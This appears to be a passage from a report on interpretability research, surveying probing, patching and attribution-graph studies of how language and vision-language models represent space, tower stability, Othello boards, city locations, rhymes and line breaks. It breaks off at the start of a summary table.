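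Across the nine models, the score dropped by about 0.10 per added cube (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.197), so the evidence for a general bias is fairly weak. Alibaba's Qwen models did not show the trend. Nobody ran the test on o3.

The result rules out that a model like InternVL3-78B applies the centre-of-mass rule accurately, because the rule would give the same answer at every height. It doesn't show what the model does instead, since two different explanations would produce the same scores. The model may have learned to associate tall things with falling. Or it may extract less detail about each cube in a taller tower, because the cubes take up less of the picture, and answer "unstable" more often when the details are unclear.

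Models' sensitivity to small changes in a question is similarly hard to explain. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it 78 times, compared with 11 times for the other three variants combined, although all four had the same logic. Something else about that variant must have affected the answers, but the scores can't show what. Recall of familiar material is easier to identify. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, ignoring the detail that had changed.

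Models can also fail to react to a change that matters. Four Claude models gave identical answers to both *DominoBench* twins in 50% to 69% of pairs. They might not have compared the relevant quantities, or they might have simulated the scene so roughly that they missed a difference of a quarter of a square. A person watching a nearly balanced seesaw could make the same mistake.

Even high accuracy does not show how a model judges stability. In the ShapeStacks study, training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on worked answers and then with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 77.1%, almost level with the human experts. On a different task, where an outside force acts on a stack, it scored 50.9%, barely above its 50.4% before training. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), a model reached 94.3% on the type of tower it had trained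 on but only 60% on photographs of real towers.

The small model could have failed the new task even if it had learned the centre-of-mass rule, because the task looked different from ShapeStacks and also required it to predict the effect of a push. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it had learned only what stable ShapeStacks images look like. Another version, trained only on stacks of two or three objects, improved from 58.0% to 68.3% on taller ones, so it had learned something that applied to heights it hadn't trained on. It may have learned the rule itself, or only to check whether neighbouring blocks line up.

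## What has been found inside models about space and stability?

Test scores can't show whether a model that is good at judging the stability of towers has learned the centre-of-mass rule or a simpler substitute, so researchers have also examined models' activations. They have found information in them about board games, cities, household objects and towers. In a few cases, changing this information also changed the model's output. None of the studies below traces the full computation from the description of a stack to a judgement about its stability.

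### A board inside a game-playing model

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, only lists of the squares where the players had put their discs.

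After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than its 27% on an untrained copy of the network. A slightly more powerful probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at its best layer. Its error on the untrained copy stayed above 25%, which suggests that it wasn't simply working out the board by itself from traces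 of the moves.

The most important step was the intervention, in which Li and colleagues adjusted the activations little by little until the probe reported a board with one disc flipped. They had to repeat this in every later layer, because those layers also drew on information from before the change. Othello-GPT's predicted moves then shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board, so the model was using the board information to choose moves.

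The linear probe had failed because it was trained to identify each piece's colour, while the model represents whose piece it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was, and these probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. The direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for colour gets contradictory examples. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the model represents the information in different categories from those the researcher chose.

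### Reading a map from a language model

Othello-GPT learned one game with known rules. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in Llama 2, a family of general language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of many places through each model, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude:

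Ŷ = AW, where W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A holds the activations for one place, and the matching rows of Y and Ŷ hold its true and predicted coordinates. The formula for W gives the weights that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty, whose strength is λ, makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Multiplying another place's activations by W predicts its coordinates.

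Gurnee and Tegmark found that a probe could predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations, so the activations carry information about where places are. This doesn't mean that the model contains anything like a map, because a probe could get Lyon's coordinates roughly right even if the activations for "Lyon" recorded only that it is in France.

A probe with thousands of weights can also succeed by memorising, which a test on random labels can reveal. In the control task, a version of this test that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, each noun gets one random label, such as 1 for "brick" and 0 for "egg", and keeps it in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorising the label of each noun. A probe that scores 95% on roundness and 60% on the random labels has probably found information about roundness in the model. If it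 scores 93% on the random labels instead, it may only have memorised which nouns are round. Testing the probe only on nouns that were not in its training data also guards against this, because memorised labels don't help with new nouns.

Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this in a smaller model, GPT-Neo, with prompts that named a city and ended "is located in the country of". Partway through the run, they changed the city's activations so that a probe would place the city closer to its true location or further from it. Shifting the probe's estimate closer raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while shifting it further away cut accuracy to almost zero.

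Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's activations already encoded the locations about as well as the model could use them. That may be right, but 80 rounds of pushing the activations the wrong way could also have damaged other information, and almost any damage would lower accuracy. In a more specific test, they pushed the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if location mattered. But the changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer, so it probably relied only slightly on location.

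### Above, below, left and right

Stacking depends on where objects are relative to each other. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues studied how Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, represents such relations. They combined 61 nouns with six relations to make sentences such as "The cup is above the table." A linear probe identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at each of the three layers they report, on sentences about objects that were not in the probe's training data.

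Tehenan and colleagues also examined the directions that the probe had found. If the model represented space tidily, "above" and "below" would point in opposite directions, and "above and to the right" would be the sum of "above" and "right". They found such a pattern after reducing the activations to a few dimensions, where the diagonal relations in a flat plane were on average only 6° from the sum of their parts. In the full activations, the average was 67°. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are usually close to 90° apart, so 67° suggests some shared structure, but most of the pattern appears only after the reduction has discarded whatever doesn't fit it.

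To test whether the model uses these directions, they added one of them to the activations and asked the model where the object was:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for a relation such as "left", and α sets how strongly to push. The model named the intended relation in 446 of 600 trials. Out of 100 trials for each relation, it succeeded in all of them for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front of" and only 5 for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" was harder to isolate because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain why the model did so much worse on "behind", which is a single word.

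They conclude that the model has a basic spatial world model and uses it, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Every sentence stated the relation outright, so a program that searched for the word "above" would also have scored 100%. The intervention has the same weakness, because they counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the right word. Adding the "above" direction may have changed where the model represented an object, or it may only have made the word "above" more likely.

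The six relations also leave out whether one object holds up another, which matters most in a stack. For example, a lamp hanging from the ceiling can be above a table without the table holding it up.

### Combining relations and following moves

A better test asks for a relation that the text doesn't state. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, published in March 2026, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three types of multiple-choice question:

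- Relations: one question places B to the left of A, C and D in a line behind B, and E to the right of D. Where is E, seen from A? The answer is "behind", because the step to the left and the step to the right cancel out.
- Orientation: someone faces north and makes a series of turns. Which way are they facing at the end?
- Movement: a point starts at (0, 0, 0), and a list of instructions moves, rotates or reflects it. Where does it end up?

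The questions were in English, Chinese and Arabic, with 2,000 for training the probes and 200 for testing in each category and language. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning. On the English questions, the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions got 49% right on relations, 28% on orientation and 62% on movement, where guessing would give 25%.

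The probes had to predict the correct position or direction from the activations. The table shows the results for English as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The same tests were also run on a Llama model.

| Question type | Qwen2.5-7B: correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B: best probe R² | Llama-3-8B: correct answers | Llama-3-8B: best probe R² |
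|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Orientation | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Movement | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

The probes did about equally well on both models, although Qwen answered about half of the relations and movement questions correctly and Llama almost none. Llama's scores are so far below chance that the answer format probably contributed. Even so, probes can decode as much information from the activations of a model that nearly always fails as from those of one that often succeeds.

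An R² of about 0.4 is also modest, and a probe could achieve part of it by counting how often "left" and "right" appear. In Qwen, the information peaked in the middle layers and had mostly faded by the last ones. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't carry it through to the answer. It could also mean that an earlier layer has already used the position to choose a letter, so the position no longer has to be kept in the last layers.

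For the movement questions, they therefore also ran a second prompt with one instruction reversed, such as "right" instead of "left", and patched its middle-layer activations into the original run. The answer shifted towards the one that fitted the altered instructions, most strongly when they patched layers 14 to 18. This is good evidence that information in those layers affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the information is a position, because the patch transfers every difference between the two runs, including any record of the changed word itself.

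They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on movement questions by 14.5%, while removing other features had almost no effect. They report a 29% drop on orientation questions, which is hard to interpret because accuracy was already close to chance before the removal. The important features for the three types of question overlapped by only 12% to 18%. One would expect more overlap if Qwen used a single internal scene for every spatial question.

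### Towers whose stability a probe can read

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) is the study closest to the stacking puzzle. In it, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts both text and images, learned to judge one type of tower almost perfectly but did poorly on photographs of real towers. The paper also reports how well that training carried over to related tasks and what the model's activations contained.

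The pictures show two to four cubes in a simulator. All the cubes are perfectly aligned except one, which is either off centre on top of the tower or on the floor beside it. Each copy of the model learned one of four tasks: judging whether the tower is stable, sliding the top cube to the most stable position, sliding the cube on the floor until it lines up with the tower, or sliding and lifting that cube onto the top. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning and others from examples of correct answers.

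In each cell of the table, the first number is for reinforcement learning and the second is for learning from examples. The maximum score is 1 for judging stability, where guessing would score 0.5, and 20 for the other tasks. Unreadable answers and moves that leave the tower unstable lose points, so scores can be negative.

| Tested on | Trained on judging stability | Trained on sliding the top cube | Trained on sliding the floor cube | Trained on sliding and lifting |
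|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 | −0.26 / 0.51 |
| Sliding the top cube | 10.63 / 12.17 | 20.00 / 20.00 | 0.04 / −0.06 | 0.75 / −0.21 |
| Sliding the floor cube | −0.37 / −0.37 | −0.15 / −0.26 | 20.00 / 20.00 | 5.40 / 19.32 |
| Sliding and lifting | −0.72 / −0.76 | −0.54 / −0.58 | 3.74 / −5.00 | 17.31 / 19.86 |

Some of the failures have little to do with physics. The score of −5.00 means every answer was unreadable, presumably because the model gave one number where the task required two. The score of −0.26 also reflects unreadable answers, which made up 58% of the total, and 74% of the others were correct.

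The most revealing failure was in transferring from one sliding task to the other. In both, the model must give a single number that moves a cube sideways until it lines up with the tower, and the tasks differ mainly in how far away the cube starts. A model that had learned how distance in the picture relates to distance in its answer should manage both, but the copies that had mastered the top cube scored below zero on the floor cube.

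The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations for 600 of the pictures with a misplaced top cube. The probes could predict both the tower's stability and the top cube's distance from the centre with high accuracy throughout the model. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. The probes did about as well on the original model as on the trained copies. But when asked directly, the original model judged stability much less accurately than the probes did.

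The paper points out that a few pixels along the horizontal centre line of these pictures are enough to determine whether the tower is stable. The camera and the size of the cubes never change, and only one cube is ever out of place. The activations may therefore only preserve details of the picture, which the probes, rather than the model, turned into a judgement about stability. If so, the results don't show that the model knew which towers were stable and failed to use the knowledge. Unlike Li and colleagues, who did so with Othello-GPT, the researchers didn't change the decoded information to see whether the model's answers would follow.

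Some learning did carry over. The copies that had learned to slide the top cube through reinforcement learning judged stability correctly 79% of the time, although the original model was already above chance. In a test with an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copies that had learned to slide the top cube from examples then learned to judge stability faster than the original did. After 100 steps of extra training, they were right 78% to 84% of the time. The original was still behind, even though all its answers were readable by then. Learning to slide the cube seems to have given the model something useful for judging stability, but it needed more training before it could use it.

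### Accurate orbits without gravity

Even when an intervention shows that a model uses some piece of information for the task it was trained on, the model may be unable to use that information for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

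Newton's law explains such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output this force, using a small share of the true values, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simpler predictor given the true masses and positions, so the task was possible.

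Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello, retraining models on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the board. A model that organises games by their boards should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. A model trained to output the whole board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

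This result is mostly compatible with the earlier Othello work, though it seems to contradict it. If a probe gets each square wrong 1.7% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about a third of the time. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict legal moves, so training didn't reward it for tracking details of the board that don't affect which moves are legal. Retraining on a few examples is also a demanding test. A model that fails it can't easily put the information to a new use, but may still have it.

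Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) challenge the orbit result more directly in *From Kepler to Newton*. They point out that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out the force. Liu and colleagues instead trained small transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added to make the models robust, and varied how many past positions the models could use.

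When a model was given 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from the activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When a model was given only two, the probe could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that the first kind of model continues a curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while the second calculates forces, as Newton did. They relied on probes alone, so they haven't shown that either model uses what the probe reads. The result is still a plausible example of a small design choice leading to a different method. The ellipse models also made more accurate long-range predictions, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to which models encoded the force best.

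A language model could be in a similar position with stacks. People mostly write about ordinary stacks, so rules such as "flat things go low" may predict that text as well as the centre-of-mass rule would.

### From the words of the puzzle to the answer

None of these studies identifies the circuit, or connected parts of a model, that handles stacking, support, balance or physical plausibility. An and colleagues remark that mechanistic studies "have rarely targeted spatial cognition". The tower study cites 2025 work, also based on probes, which found that the image-processing part of such models picks up cues about whether a scene is physically possible, even when the model answers wrongly.

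For the puzzle about the book, eggs, laptop, bottle and nail, these are the main links that remain untraced:

- **From names to properties.** The word "egg" has to bring up roundness and fragility, and "laptop" has to bring up flatness. The work on cities makes it likely that activations carry facts like these, but it doesn't show which of them a model uses when it plans a stack.
- **From "nine" to a square.** GPT-4 arranged the eggs three by three. It may have done so because 3 × 3 = 9, because it had read about similar arrangements, or because a square supports a laptop well.
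- **From positions to support.** Tehenan and colleagues read relations that the prompt had already stated. The puzzle states none, so the model has to come up with them, and it has to distinguish "above" from "resting on".
- **From an arrangement to its stability.** The tower study decoded stability from pictures in which a single cube was out of line. It didn't look for a combined centre of mass of several different objects, or for stability in a written description.
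- **From stability to a choice.** If the eggs count as one layer, the puzzle allows 120 possible orders. GPT-4 may have compared a few of them or gone straight to one.
- **From the choice to the text.** When GPT-4 wrote that the book goes at the bottom, its activations may already have contained the laptop's place on top of the eggs. Or it may have chosen each object only when it reached that step, using the steps it had already written.

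## Which behaviours have been traced through a model, and how completely?

Researchers have not traced how models handle the stacking puzzle, but they have traced parts of other behaviours, including how one model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line and how it judges whether the next word will fit on a line. Some of these explanations hold for one prompt and others for thousands, but even those that hold for thousands can leave out most of what the model computes on each prompt.

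### Two early circuits

The best-known circuit completes repeated phrases. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. At the position of "Sally", one attention head has stored the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, has a query that matches this stored information, so it attends to "Sally" and copies the name to the output. Anthropic researchers worked this out in 2021 in two-layer transformers with no feed-forward layers, and later found induction heads in larger models.

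In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for a grammatical task in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use that information to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. When the team replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages, the model kept 87% of the usual gap between the logits of the two names. The explanation covers one type of sentence and leaves out how the feed-forward layers contribute.

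### How an attribution graph works

Because single neurons are so hard to label, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced those in the feed-forward layers with features that are easier to label, although Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through the neurons themselves. The Anthropic method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how one prompt leads to one next token. Researchers make it as follows:

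1. They train a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers. Each of its units, or features, reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once.
2. They run the prompt through the original model and record where the imitation falls short. The missing amounts become error nodes, which nobody can interpret.
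3. They freeze the attention, so that every head moves information between the same positions and in the same proportions as in the original run. With the errors added back, this replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. They calculate how strongly each node affects each later one. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens.
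5. They prune the graph, which can have millions of connections, down to the nodes and connections that most affect the output.
6. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features that do similar jobs.

The calculation in step 4 is simple because the attention can't change. The effect of a feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the "Austin" feature's input. The total input is the sum of these contributions from all connected features.

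Pruning makes a graph readable but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues score completeness from 0 to 1, based on how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from other nodes left in the graph, excluding error nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

A finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. These tests are fairly coarse, since Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed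 in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers.

Freezing the attention also hides part of the computation. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why any head attended to that position, which is what the induction circuit explains. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. That has helped, but the resulting attention circuits are usually still complicated.

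### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The replacement had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and an average error of about 22%.

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and both groups raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

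When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. The swap shows that the middle step, Texas, affects the output, but not how much that link normally contributes.

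Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested how general this result is. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Labelling a graph by hand can take one to two hours, so they had a language model do it for about five cents per graph. (*ADAG* (2026) automates this work differently.) The labelling model found a group of features for the middle step for 97 of the questions. For two of the other three, the features were present but the labelling model missed them.

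The labelling model could read each question, so its labels may have been biased towards the expected state or country. Suppressing the features it had grouped made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely, which reduces this concern. The intervention also worked on questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly, so Gemma can represent the right state and still fail to name its capital. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

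### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line, because it writes one token at a time.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made Haiku write a different line that led naturally to "habit". Changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped select the earlier word "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

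They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan, or the replacement model may have no features for some of the planned words. The result is still relevant to the last untraced part of the stacking puzzle, which is whether GPT-4 had decided where to put the laptop before it wrote the first step. It shows that a model can represent a later word and choose earlier words to fit it. But a rhyme requires the model to represent only one word in advance, while a stacking plan involves the order of five kinds of object.

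Automatic labelling also lets researchers look for planning in ordinary text. Patel and colleagues drew graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia extracts, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. In one of the two that stood out, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma later named the Flathead River. That looks like planning, but nobody altered the river features to check, as researchers had done with features in the rhyme study.

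Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, which also include two-digit addition, all come from these successes. They write that even in these cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Haiku refused a request in scrambled letters for malware, they couldn't trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

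### Deciding where to break a line

The most thoroughly explained behaviour in a commercial model is line breaking. Some training text, such as old emails and computer code, has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how much space is left, although it receives only tokens and nothing marks the margin. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku does this on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually breaks lines in the right places by the third line.

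Gurnee and colleagues traced four steps in how Haiku breaks lines of text. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has used 42, and the next word is "aluminum" followed by a full stop. The space, word and full stop take ten characters and only eight are left, so Haiku starts a new line.

**Counting the characters used.** The embedding of each token carries information about its length. Several attention heads in the first layer estimate how many characters separate the current token from the last line break. Each head roughly multiplies a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Each estimate is crude, but the summed output of five heads predicts the count well (R² of 0.93), and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

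The model stores the count as a position along a curve, much like the circles in the modular-addition network. The curve winds through six dimensions of the residual stream, and ten features each cover a stretch of it. Storing 150 counts along a straight line would either require very large values for the highest counts or put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish. A winding curve keeps neighbours apart without large values. A matrix can also rotate the curve, which the model needs to do later.

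**Finding the width.** At each line break, the model represents the length of the line that just ended as a position on a similar curve.

**Comparing the two.** Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the width. If c is the point for the characters used and v is the point for the line width, a head's attention score is

score = (W_Q c) · (W_K v)

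The matrices W_Q and W_K turn the two curves so that the score is highest when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, which indicates that the margin is near. A single head can't measure the distance precisely; one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, for example. Other heads turn the curves by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances near the margin.

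Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie along almost perpendicular directions, so eight characters left with a ten-character word gives a different point from ten characters left with an eight-character word. A single flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to predict line breaks in real text, it achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen place that needs a break above one that doesn't 91% of the time.

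They checked the main steps by intervention. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse where a line break came next and hardly affected other tokens. They could also make Haiku act as if it had used a different number of characters:

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

Here μ_original is the average activation for the true count, and μ_c is the average for a new count c. Changing the count this way affected whether Haiku broke the line, as did changing the estimate of the space left.

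Gurnee and colleagues also tested the explanation on text it hadn't been built from. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark a new starting point in files that record changes to code. If these heads help to count, putting "@@" in ordinary prose should disrupt the count. It did, and Haiku became much less likely to break the line in the right place. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that disrupted line breaks most were mainly common in code.

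The researchers found this mechanism only after drawing an attribution graph. They had made little progress with probes and patching alone, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. A linear probe would also have been misleading, since it predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 even though the model stores the count on a curve.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles documents whose line width changes, or what happens when several next words of different lengths are plausible. They also didn't explain in the same detail how it chooses the next word. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up on openly available models and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it handles line breaks.

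Of the behaviours explained in this much detail, line breaking is the most similar to the stacking puzzle. Both require comparing a position with an edge, which a transformer can do with boundary heads like Haiku's. But in line breaking, the model can add up the characters in a line from the tokens in its context, and it was trained on a great many correctly broken lines. To apply the centre-of-mass rule to the laptop and bottle, it would have to estimate sizes and weights that the prompt doesn't give, then average positions according to weight.

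### Training models that are easier to trace

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried training language models whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

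The clearest example is a circuit that closes quoted text in Python, which must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening mark. Another has a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output as its value, to copy the type of mark to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and performs the task almost perfectly by itself. Deleting it from the model severely damages performance on the task.

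A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the 0.1 that a single bracket averages over 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they also use some kind of average.

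Gao and colleagues interpreted only three of the 20 circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each one took about a day. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

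The researchers therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the wrong mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Another limitation is that a part researchers have explained on one task may do something else in other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by testing whether individual weights can be understood across all the text the model trained on.

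### Following a logical argument

Work on logical reasoning has so far produced broader but less detailed explanations. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion weights on short logic problems in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For example, if A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B", is C true? (It is, because B is false.) The problems covered 11 rules of logic, and some required an intermediate conclusion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

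Chen's team replaced the activations for each part of the prompt, one part at a time, with averages. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the layout of the prompt. Patching showed that information collects at the last token of each part, and that the middle layers retrieve from the facts whether A and B are true.

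The same pattern appeared in all four models, which is stronger evidence that it is general than finding a circuit in one model would be. But it shows where the information is and how it moves, and explains much less about how a model works out that "not A or not B" is true. The finding also covers only pairs of problems, differing in one fact, where the model answered both correctly. When the facts came first, the best model did this for 77% of the pairs and the worst for 35%. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time, so some of the weaker models' successes may have been luck.

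### How much the explanations cover

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The bracket and line-breaking studies come closest to this, though neither covers arbitrary inputs, because in each the researchers used their explanation to predict mistakes and then made the model produce them.

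The percentages in the table can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. For example, the 87% for GPT-2 small is a share of a difference between two scores, while the 97 out of 100 for Gemma is the number of questions in which researchers found one particular step.

| Behaviour | Model | Share explained | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
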